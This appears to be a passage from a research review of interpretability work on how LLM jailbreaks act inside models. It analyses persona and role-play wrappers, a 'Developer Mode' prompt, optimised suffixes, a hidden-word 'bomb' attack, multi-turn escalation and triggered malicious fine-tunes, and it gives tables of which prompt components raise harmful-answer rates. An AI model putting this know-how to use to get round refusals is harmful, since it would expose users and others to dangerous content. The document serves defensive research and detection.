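Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, although their harm scores hardly changed. The researchers take this as further evidence that harm and refusal are separate. But they report similar results for the refusal representation, so a model can apparently start complying without much change in its refusal score either. That score follows refusal well under ordinary conditions but doesn't fully determine it.

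The layer at which signals are measured matters as well as the token. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also proposes separate axes for recognising harm and acting on that recognition, and reports that the two signals are entangled in early layers and become independent in deep ones. If so, an attack could appear to lower both signals at an early layer and only one at a later layer.

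### Predicting which attacks will succeed

The main evidence for different mechanisms comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and used an automated classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful. They report 10,800 attempts, 300 more than those numbers imply, perhaps because the dataset also includes the plain prompts.

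For each of five models, they trained probes to predict from the last prompt token whether an attack would succeed. The linear probe was a logistic regression:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}x + w_0)}}$$

They also tried two non-linear probes, a small transformer and a network with one hidden layer of eight units. While a linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence, a non-linear probe can learn how they interact, for example that a persona helps an attack only when the prompt also requires the response to begin in a particular way.

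When the training and test prompts came from the same jailbreak methods, probe accuracy was over 80% in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% in Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and accuracy was often worse than guessing. It was consistently higher only in Ministral, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different methods exploit distinct features, though they accept that there could be a universal feature their probes can't detect.

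The probes may have learned to recognise the methods themselves, which would also explain these results. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of prompts from two methods, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time. A probe could predict success with 90% accuracy just by recognising the method, without learning how either attack works, but this would not help it with a third method. Success rates in the study did vary widely. In Ministral, for example, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best one over 90%. Balancing successes and failures within each method would remove this shortcut, but Kirch and colleagues balanced them only across the whole dataset.

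Some of the test sets were also small. In Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful method worked on 14% of prompts, or about 42 out of 300, and the median method on 2%. Poor accuracy on a method with so few successes is weak evidence about its mechanism.

Kirch and colleagues also steered the models with their probes to test whether the features the probes had found were causal. They added or subtracted the linear probe's $w$ at every token. For the non-linear probes, they adjusted each activation in small steps until the probe's prediction moved by a set amount. Steering with the hidden-layer probe worked best. It nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers in one direction and, in the other, reduced it more than fine-tuning on the same data did. The researchers chose settings that had little effect on the models' scores on a general-knowledge test.

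These interventions show that the probes picked up something that affects compliance, but they don't show that jailbreak families work through different mechanisms. The researchers tested them on 100 plain harmful requests, using probes trained on a mixture of jailbreak methods. The non-linear probe's advantage is also hard to interpret, because it adjusts each activation differently, while the linear probe shifts every activation by the same vector. That flexibility might explain some of the advantage even if the relevant features were linear.

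These results are compatible with those of Ball and colleagues, because one intervention can stop two kinds of attack even when a probe trained on one kind misses the other. In the earlier example with $s = h - c$, raising $h$ can stop both the persona attack and the story attack. But a probe trained only on persona attacks would learn to detect a low $h$, so it would miss the story attack, where $h$ is still 4.

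In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) also found a difference between families. Persona-style jailbreaks transferred from one model to another far more often than cipher-based ones. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. This is plausible, although models may also differ in how well they can read a given cipher.

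### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Any average over a family can hide differences between its members. Two persona prompts might succeed for different reasons, or one prompt might work differently for a question about violence and a question about hacking. Kumar and Ahuja therefore developed LOCA, a method that explains a single successful jailbreak by finding a small set of changes that make the model refuse it. The method starts with a jailbreak and the plain request that the model refused, then goes through four steps:

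1. Match the tokens of the two prompts. If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 30, LOCA repeats each plain token three times. The assistant-start tokens are identical, so they match one to one.
2. For every token in the jailbreak and every SAE feature, estimate what would happen if that feature returned to its value in the plain request.
3. Make the change with the best estimated effect, and leave the rest of the activation alone.
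4. Recalculate the estimates and repeat until the model's first output token matches the one from the original refusal.

The estimate in step 2 multiplies a gradient by a difference. For jailbreak token $i$ and feature direction $v$, it is

$$d(i, v) = \bigl[\nabla_{x_{j,i}} \text{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^{\top} v\bigr]\;\bigl[(x_{o,m(i)} - x_{j,i})^{\top} v\bigr]$$

Here $x_{j,i}$ is the jailbreak activation and $x_{o,m(i)}$ is the matching activation from the plain request. $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible first token after the plain request and the jailbreak. KL measures how far apart $p_o$ and $p_j$ are and is zero when they are identical, so LOCA selects the most negative $d$. For example, a feature with a gradient of 0.2 and a difference of −3 has an estimate of −0.6, while one with a gradient of −0.5 and a difference of 0.5 has an estimate of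 −0.25, so LOCA would change the first feature.

The recalculation matters because features can overlap. Two features might each look useful at the start, but changing one could make the other redundant.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on successful jailbreaks from the dataset by Kirch and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored the refusal's first token after an average of six to eight changes in early layers. Adapted versions of the methods by Lee and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues usually failed even after 20 changes. Those methods had a different purpose, and they average their gradients over tokens, which makes it hard to find where a change matters. An ablation on Gemma 2 2B supports this explanation, as LOCA did worse without token-specific gradients or recalculation. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, LOCA needed about nine changes and succeeded only from around layer 36 onwards.

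The tokens LOCA selected also fit the findings of Zhao and colleagues. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's instruction. By the middle layers, it tended to change assistant-start tokens and punctuation, as one would expect if a later stage gathers information from the request and turns it into a refusal.

Kumar and Ahuja examine a prompt from AutoDAN, an automated attack method, in which Llama is told to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal: strengthening a feature for harmful requests on an assistant-start token and weakening a feature for harmless coding requests on a punctuation token in the instruction. They infer that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal-related concept and made the request look like a coding task. This reading is reasonable and fits the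 "Developer Mode" framing, although the feature labels have the problems discussed earlier.

The explanation was less clear at layer 3, where restoring refusal took five changes. The first weakened a generic-text feature on the word "fabricating", in an instruction to make up any missing information. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the model treated fabricated answers as harmless, but a generic-text feature is weak evidence for such a specific claim. The last change restored refusal even though it strengthened a feature that normally responds most to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja say they have probably misinterpreted this feature.

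LOCA's measure of refusal is also crude. If the original refusal begins with "I", LOCA counts an intervention as successful when the new answer also begins with "I", even if the full sentence is "I can help with that". Kumar and Ahuja also judged some complete answers and report cases where the first token was misleading.

Even when refusal returns, LOCA may have found only one of several explanations. It makes the change that looks best at each step, so another small set of changes might work equally well. The features it selects differ between the refused and successful prompts, which makes them better candidates than arbitrary features that can force a refusal. But undoing a jailbreak by changing a feature doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked through that feature.

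To help find out whether jailbreak families work through different features, a researcher could run LOCA on hundreds of persona prompts and hundreds of persuasion prompts, then check whether the same features recur within each family. Kumar and Ahuja show that LOCA can explain individual jailbreaks, but they don't report whether the explanations group by family. Their test set also contains more examples of the methods that succeed most often.

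### When the topic only appears in the answer

An attack can also work because the model hasn't identified the harmful topic when it starts to answer. Anthropic researchers traced an example in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Their prompt included a phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and asked the model to put the letters together, explain how to make one and answer immediately. The model wrote the word and began to give information about making a bomb, then stopped and declined to continue.

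To trace what happened, the researchers built a substitute for the model's MLPs that has 30 million features and is easier to interpret. They then mapped which features contributed to each output token and tested the resulting hypotheses by editing features in the original model. The substitute copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the method can show how features interact but not why the model attends to one token instead of another.

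When the request was plain, the word "bomb" activated weapon features. Together with "make", these activated features for making a bomb, then features for dangerous requests and refusal, and finally the word "I" at the start of a refusal. When the word was hidden, the model worked out its letters through separate processes that each favoured part of the output, and their results never combined into an internal representation of a bomb. The model assigned about 10% probability to misspellings such as "BOMBO", which fits this explanation.

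Writing the word did not immediately lead to a refusal either. Features for bombs and for a "how to" request were now active, but features for making a bomb were not. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active at only about 30% and 10% of their strength on the plain request. Activating a feature for making a bomb at this point, at ten times its later strength, could cause an immediate refusal, but activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. This suggests that the model had represented the bomb and the "how to" request separately but had not yet combined them.

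Once the model had written "To make a bomb", the features for making a bomb were about 80% as strong as on the plain request. The model still usually finished the sentence, then refused at the start of the next one. Asking it not to use punctuation made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

The explanation is incomplete because the key step seems to depend on attention, which the researchers' method doesn't trace. When they switched off the features for a new sentence, the model refused directly if they kept the attention patterns fixed, but continued to comply if they let the patterns change. They also say that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are among its successes.

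However, this failure differs from the ones Zhao and colleagues describe. With an optimised suffix, the harm signal is usually present in the prompt but refusal is weak. In the hidden-word attack, the model doesn't assemble the harmful request until after it has started to answer, so a low harm score at the end of the prompt would not mean that the attack had suppressed anything.

Timing may also matter for attacks that escalate over many turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that under one such attack, Crescendo, models often represented the responses as more benign than harmful, especially as the number of turns increased. Each step can look acceptable in context even if the conversation leads to a harmful answer.

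### Reported changes by family

For several other families, the evidence covers one attack or one part of the process. Park, Park and Kang (2025) identified attention heads with a causal role in the attack that rewords a request in the past tense. For translation, *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) reports that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, but that models often separate harmful and harmless prompts poorly. Translation may therefore weaken the recognition of harm while leaving the refusal direction much the same.

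Optimised suffixes are the jailbreak family with the clearest effect on refusal, but they seem to affect more than the refusal direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found that a suffix's ability to transfer was associated with both how strongly it pushed activations away from the refusal direction and how far it shifted them in perpendicular directions.

The table below includes results from earlier sections. Empty cells mean that none of these studies reports an internal change for that kind of attack.

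| Family | Internal change reported | Models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and role-play | Shift overlaps with those of other attacks (Ball and colleagues); a "Developer Mode" prompt weakened a harmful-request feature (Kumar and Ahuja) | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B, MPT 7B; Llama 3.1 8B | Moderate for the overlap; one prompt for the feature |
| Hypothetical and fictional settings | A component for hypothetical tone counts against refusal (Pan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Weak, since nobody removed the component on its own |
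| Demanded opening | Shift overlaps with those of other attacks (Ball and colleagues) | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B, MPT 7B | Moderate |
| Persuasion | Harm score sometimes becomes negative (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B | Moderate, but correlational and partly dependent on wording |
| Rewriting in the past tense | Specific attention heads contribute to the attack (Park and colleagues) | Safety-trained chat models | Causal, for one kind of rewriting |
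| Hidden words | Harmful topic not represented until the answer begins (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strong for one prompt, with the role of attention unexplained |
| Ciphers and unusual scripts | | | |
| Translation | Refusal direction nearly unchanged, but harmful and harmless prompts poorly separated (*Refusal Direction is Universal*) | Chat models in several languages | Moderate |
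| Optimised suffixes | Refusal score falls while harm score usually stays positive (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B | Fairly strong for the harm score, which behaved alike in all three models |
| Automated refinement | Removing one component stopped refusal of PAIR prompts but not of other attacks (Pan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B after extra safety training | Causal, but in one model |
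| Escalation over many turns | Responses look more benign than harmful, especially in later turns (*A Representation Engineering Perspective*) | Safety-trained chat models | Moderate, for one attack |

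## What does role-play change inside the model?

Role-play prompts seem to change a model's activations in two ways. Harmful and harmless requests still produce very different activations at the words of the request, but the difference is much smaller by the time the model starts to answer. If the model takes up the role, its activations also move away from those of its usual assistant persona as it writes. The evidence comes from separate experiments, none of which shows how one change leads to the other.

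### Noticing a role and playing it

A "role-play feature" could mean either a signal that the prompt contains a role ("noticing") or a state in which the model writes as a character ("playing"). Either can occur without the other, because a model can fail to take up a role that the prompt assigns, or behave like a character that no prompt assigned. Both terms are again shorthand for patterns in activations.

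| | The prompt contains a role | The prompt contains no role |
|---|---|---|
| **The model writes in character** | "You are a pirate. Greet me." | A model trained on a villain's answers replies cruelly to a health question |
| **The model writes as usual** | "Translate into French: 'You are a pirate. Greet me.'" | An ordinary question |

A noticing feature should respond to the translation request, where the model isn't playing a pirate, but stay inactive on the health question, even though the model is playing a villain. Noticing can already show up in the prompt tokens, while playing is easiest to see in the answer tokens. The layer-14 component that responded to mentions of "ChatGPT" is therefore a noticing feature at most.

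### How to measure what a role-play prompt changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, both public test sets. They wrote a benign counterpart for each request with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They then put both versions into four role-play templates that cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a historical security analyst or a member of a red team (a group that simulates attacks to test defences).

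The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 14B. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and test set. When the requests were placed inside the wrappers, the models refused 0% to 10.4% on average. The researchers then divided the requests that a model had refused in plain form into those it stopped refusing in the wrapper and those it still refused.

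For each group, they subtracted the average activation on benign requests from the average on harmful ones. Call this contrast $r$ for plain requests and $\delta$ for wrapped ones. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their projection score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta^{\top} r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain contrast along the plain contrast's direction, and a score of 0 means the wrapped contrast has no component along that direction. The researchers calculated the score separately over the request tokens and the assistant-start tokens.

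Suppose the plain contrast at the request is (4, 0) and the wrapped one is (3.6, 1). Their inner product is 14.4 and the squared length of the plain contrast is 16, so the score is 0.9. If the plain contrast at the assistant-start tokens is (5, 0) and the wrapped one is (1, 0.5), the score there is 5/25, or 0.2. In this example, the wrapper leaves the difference between harmful and benign requests mostly intact at the request but removes most of it just before the answer.

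### Harm stays visible at the request

The real results looked much like the example. These are the average scores on AdvBench over the last quarter of each model's layers:

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Assistant start, refusal lost | Assistant start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
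| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.756 | No such requests | 0.067 | No such requests |

The score at the request is about the same whether or not the wrapper worked, but at the assistant-start tokens it is two to three times as high when the model still refused as when it complied. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, after a "relay" that they propose carries information about harm from the request to the decision to refuse. The HarmBench results show the same pattern, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal have separate signals at these two positions.

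But the contrast had also lost about 70% of its strength in the prompts that the models still refused. Models can evidently refuse without the full contrast, so a low score at the assistant-start tokens doesn't by itself mean that the model will comply.

The score can fall because the contrast gets shorter or because it changes direction. In the example, the wrapped contrast at assistant start is about 22% as long as the plain one and points in nearly the same direction. In the real models, the contrast both shortened and changed direction. On AdvBench, the wrapped contrast was 88% to 99% as long as the plain one at the request but only 17% to 29% as long at assistant start, where its direction also changed considerably. Shortening distinguished the two groups more consistently than the change of direction did. It was greater for lost refusals in all 20 comparisons where both groups had any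 requests, while the change of direction was greater in only 13.

One reason to be careful with the word "relay" is that part of the difference between the two positions follows from how these models are built. A token's activation can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones, so instructions that come after the request can't change the activations at the request. The researchers acknowledge this and say they have not identified a mechanism that transfers the information.

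The score at the request may also partly measure wording. A harmful request and its benign counterpart contain some different words, and any difference caused by those words would probably remain under almost any wrapper. A high score could therefore mean that the model still represents the harm, but it is safer to conclude only that the model still distinguishes the two requests.

The plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a short system message ("You are a helpful assistant") that the wrapped prompts lacked, so some of the measured change might come from removing that message. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its prompts had none in either condition, and it showed the same pattern. The system message is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could still have affected the size of the scores in Llama and Qwen.

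Some groups were also tiny. Llama, for example, still refused only four eligible AdvBench requests with the threat analyst wrapper. The researchers repeated the comparison without the smallest groups and with the same plain contrast for every group. The gap at assistant start remained in all three models that had both kinds of request.

Letting Qwen 3 14B write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much. It still gave harmful answers to 91.6% of wrapped AdvBench requests, down from 97.4% without reasoning.

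### The parts of a role-play prompt work together

A role-play jailbreak usually does more than assign a role, so Chowdhury and colleagues split each wrapper into three parts. The persona says who the model is and what its assignment is. The scenario presents the request as part of a situation. The suffix gives the task, the rules and the format of the answer. (It is ordinary text, unlike the optimised suffixes of earlier sections.) The researchers then tested every combination of these parts on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. The averages below are for Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5:

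| Parts around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona alone raised the rate of harmful answers by only about 4 percentage points, but adding it to a prompt that already had a scenario raised the rate by 31 points. Similarly, the scenario added 5 points to a plain request but 39 points to a request with a suffix. With Qwen 3 included, the scenario's effect in prompts without a persona was 35 points larger when the suffix was present.

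When there was a persona, the suffix made the scenario slightly less effective, by 9 points. This may be partly because the rate had less room to rise, but it could also come from labelling errors. A language model judged the answers and marked about 9,300 of 58,500 as uncertain. If all the uncertain labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the sign of either interaction could change, but the large increases from adding a scenario to a suffix, or a suffix to a scenario, would remain.

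These results make it hard to find a "role-play feature" by comparing plain requests with complete jailbreaks. The comparison would mix the effect of the persona with the effects of the scenario and the instructions about the answer, and the persona may matter least of the three. A persona feature could therefore exist and still explain little about why the attack works.

Prompts with similar refusal rates can differ in how often they produce harmful answers. Prompts with a persona and a scenario were refused almost as often as prompts with a scenario and a suffix, but their rate of harmful answers was 15 percentage points lower. In the remaining cases, the model neither refused nor gave any real help.

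### Edits that restore refusal

If the weaker contrast at assistant start helps cause the harmful answers, strengthening it should bring refusal back. The researchers tested this by adding the missing part of the contrast, $r - \delta$, to the activations at the assistant-start tokens, one layer at a time and at several strengths. In the earlier example, $r - \delta$ would be $(5, 0) - (1, 0.5) = (4, -0.5)$.

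With the best settings, the edit made Llama refuse every AdvBench request that the wrappers had stopped it from refusing. It restored refusal for 92% to 100% of these requests in Gemma 2 and 71% to 100% in Qwen 2.5. Results varied more in Qwen 3, where the edit restored nearly all refusals for the red-team wrapper but almost none for the military one.

This shows that the activations at these few tokens can control refusal even when the prompt stays the same. The percentages probably overestimate the effect, because the researchers used the same requests to calculate the edit, choose the settings and measure it. They describe this test as exploratory.

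For a more careful test, they calculated edits on one set of requests and tested them on 258 others. Each edit targeted one part of the wrapper. For the scenario, for example, they compared the average activations on harmful prompts with and without it, and moved the activations towards the average without it. They applied the same edit to the benign requests to see what it would cost. The table shows changes in percentage points for prompts with a scenario and a suffix but no persona:

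| Model | Scenario edit: harmful answers | Scenario edit: benign refusals | Suffix edit: harmful answers | Suffix edit: benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

The scenario edit in Gemma acted almost like a general instruction to refuse, while the suffix edits in Llama and Qwen 3 were much more selective. Both edits became less reliable when the prompt also included a persona, as a complete role-play jailbreak would. With a persona present, the scenario edit still worked well in Gemma, but it reduced harmful answers by only 14 points in Llama and not at all in Qwen 3.

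The benign refusal rate is an incomplete measure of how an edit affects benign requests, because the wrappers had already made many of the answers worse. Before any edit, the judge labelled about 40% of Llama's answers to these wrapped benign requests as harmful. The researchers can't say whether Llama had drifted into harmful content or the judge had mislabelled answers about defending against attacks. In Gemma, one scenario edit raised benign refusals from 1.6% to 100% and also raised the share of useful answers from 9.3% to 43.4%. Both could rise because a refusal can include safe advice, and most of the original answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

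### What the attention heads contribute

The edits above change a model's whole activation at a token, so they don't show which part of the network is responsible. To find out, Chowdhury and colleagues studied the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which work in parallel within each layer. They ran each request with and without the red-team wrapper's scenario, then copied the outputs of selected heads from the run without it into the run with it.

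For the scenario, replacing three heads in one layer reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points and increased refusals by 62.8 points on the 258 test requests. For the suffix, replacing the output of one MLP reduced harmful answers by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in another layer reduced them by 29.5 points. Replacing random groups with none of the selected heads had no comparable effect. Replacing one random group that included a selected scenario head reduced harmful answers by 37.2 points, so that head probably matters a lot.

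Replacing the heads' outputs increased benign refusals by less than one percentage point. This may be because the inserted outputs always came from the same request without the scenario, and Llama rarely refuses benign requests in that form. The averaged edits, by contrast, push every request in the same direction. But copying outputs isn't a practical defence, since it requires knowing which part of a prompt is the scenario and running the prompt twice.

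At least 230 of the 258 test requests had also appeared in the researchers' earlier analyses, which could have influenced their choice of heads, although they fixed that choice before the test. They call the result a replication at fixed sites, not an untouched test.

They then tested whether the scenario heads distinguish acting out an activity from analysing it, which would be close to the difference between playing a role and discussing one. The test prompts differed only in whether they told the model to carry out the activity or analyse it. Llama refused all the prompts to carry out the activity but often gave harmful answers to the analysis prompts. Copying the heads' outputs from the carry-out prompts into the analysis prompts reduced harmful answers by 44 to 59 points.

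Copying the heads' outputs between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed the rate of harmful answers, in one case by 25 points. The heads are sensitive to how the instruction is phrased, so the test can't show that they represent the difference between acting and analysing.

For the suffix, the MLP doesn't seem to work through the later heads, since replacing its output had the same effect when the researchers held those heads at their original values. Replacing both the MLP and the heads worked better than replacing either alone. The researchers didn't show that any of these parts work by changing the projection score.

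This study shows how the wording of a role-play prompt affects the difference between harmful and benign requests before the model answers. It does not directly measure whether the model notices the role-play or then writes in character.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the state a model is in when it plays a role. They listed 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and wrote five prompts to bring out each one. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character from each model. A language model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character or not at all.

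The researchers dropped the answers that weren't in character and averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens of the remaining answers. This gave each character separate role vectors for full and partial role-play. The vectors reflect what the model does with a role because they come from its answers, not from the prompts. If a model read "You are a ghost" and then answered as an ordinary assistant, that answer wouldn't count towards the ghost vector.

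They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. The models' default assistant persona was 0.03 from the evaluator end, on a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme characters. On the other main directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

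The researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all the full role vectors. This is another difference in means, and it points in roughly the same direction as the main component. A high projection on it means the model is writing like the default assistant.

Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to fully adopt harmless roles. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The prompt assigned the same role in both cases, which supports interpreting the axis as a measure of how fully the model plays a role.

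A role can have a low projection without being dangerous. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, a lower projection in the first answer correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with more harmful answers to the next question. Harmful answers were very rare when the first answer was close to the assistant end. Leaving the assistant persona seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not certain.

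Models can also drift from this persona without a role-play prompt. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious.

### Activation capping

The axis can also keep a model close to its usual persona. Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona jailbreak, such as an instruction to be a violent extremist. The jailbreaks drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without them.

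Steering towards the assistant end made harmful answers less common. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some of the models. Usually the model still answered but gave a harmless alternative, such as suggesting a boycott instead of sabotage. Counting only refusals would have missed most of this effect.

Constant steering changes every answer, including those that were fine already. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which steps in only if the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$. For a unit vector $v$ along the axis, it changes the activation to

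$$x' = x - v \,\min\left(v^{\top}x - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

If the threshold is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the method adds 1.5 units along the axis to raise the projection to 2. If the projection is 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the method caps 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, all in the second half of the network.

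They set the threshold using 912,000 earlier answers, some as the assistant and most in other characters or moods. The 25th percentile worked best, and they write that the average assistant answer lies near it. That is surprising if the assistant is near the top of the axis, unless they counted percentiles from the top. Under one reading, the cap would leave most in-character answers alone, and under the other it would change most of them.

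With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Overall performance didn't fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. This is a much better trade-off than the scenario edit in Gemma, though the two studies used different models and attacks and measured side effects differently.

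The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these same jailbreaks and tests, so capping may do somewhat worse on new ones. Even a 60% reduction would leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working, if about two thirds to nearly nine tenths worked before.

The four tests also don't measure how well a capped model handles harmless role-play, the ability that capping seems most likely to impair. In one mildly reassuring example, Qwen had to play a broker of illegal financial information, and the capped model still took the part but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. A useful further test would be whether a capped model can still write a convincing villain.

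The researchers didn't test any of the largest commercial models, and they turned off Qwen's option to reason before answering. They also suspect that a single linear direction can't fully capture the assistant persona.

### An "evil" signal in models trained to be evil

*The Assistant Axis* treats every departure from the assistant as the same kind of movement. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied one character in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on malicious answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. This made the models behave maliciously in other areas too, but hardly changed their general knowledge.

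They then tried what they call persona-aligned jailbreaks, which frame a request to suit the malicious character but avoid the usual role-play keywords. These prompts worked on at most 1% of 100 harmful instructions before the fine-tuning, and on 76% in Llama and 81% in Qwen afterwards. Since the prompts rarely worked without the fine-tuning, the results may be weak evidence about role-play attacks on ordinary chat models.

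The researchers examined the fine-tuned Qwen model using a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with a character trait, here "evil". They averaged the activations over each answer and projected the average onto this vector. The projection was high for successful persona-aligned jailbreaks and stayed near its baseline for direct malicious requests that failed. They had trained a second model to be malicious only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a rare word. In that model, the projection rose only for successful requests with the trigger.

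This also measures playing a role, because it comes from the answers. In the first model, noticing a role is an unlikely explanation, since the prompts didn't announce one. It is harder to rule out in the second, because the triggers in this part of the study included "persona: evil", which does announce a role. The researchers compared jailbreaks that worked with direct requests that failed, so one group of answers contained harmful instructions and the other contained refusals. The "evil" signal could therefore reflect the harmful text rather than a character behind it. Persona-aligned jailbreaks that failed and harmful answers given without persona framing would have made better comparisons. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

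### Playing a role without believing it

A model could play a role while the rest of its activations stay much the same. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this for factual claims. In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures such as Darwin, and probes classified statements as true or false from the model's activations. The key test used false statements that the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "ether". If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, the probes should start to classify these statements as true.

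With a suitable prompt, the model always identified itself as the character, but the probe still classified its statements as false. Even after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the statements moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. When challenged on a false claim it had just made, the fine-tuned model defended the claim only 14% of the time.

The role did have some effect inside the model, since the probe distinguished false claims that the character would have believed from false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. But this is a much smaller change than if the model had come to represent the character's false beliefs as true.

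The researchers also tested models with emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. In the Llama version, false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities moved 28% of the way towards true. When challenged on false claims across a wider range of topics, the model defended them 56% of the time.

Su and colleagues' fine-tuned models also have emergent misalignment, so their "evil" signal may reflect a deeper change than a role-play prompt produces. When the role-play comes from a prompt alone, the findings on truth and harm look more alike. The model says what the role requires, but a probe still classifies false claims as false, and harmful requests can still be distinguished from benign ones inside the model.

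## How can a prompt's framing be used to detect an attack?

The framing of a prompt can help detect an attack, but researchers haven't yet shown that it reliably separates jailbreaks from harmless role-play and fiction. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) flags a prompt only if it shows signs of both a harmful goal and a jailbreak. It wrongly flagged 3% to 81% of harmless requests inside role-play jailbreak templates, depending on the model. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector called FrameShield to flag framings that are unusual for harmless requests, but gives no separate figure for harmless fiction.

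### Four combinations of goal and framing

The main difficulty is clearest with four prompts. The table shows what three ideal detectors would do with each of them:

| Prompt | Goal | Framing | Framing detector | Harm detector | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to avoid driving home drunk | Harmless | Plain | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A novelist wants a scene in which colleagues plan a safe way home | Harmless | Fictional | Flags | Passes | Passes |
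| A user asks how to cheat in an online exam | Harmful | Plain | Passes | Flags | Passes |
| A script consultant is asked for the steps a character takes to cheat in an online exam | Harmful | Fictional | Flags | Flags | Flags |

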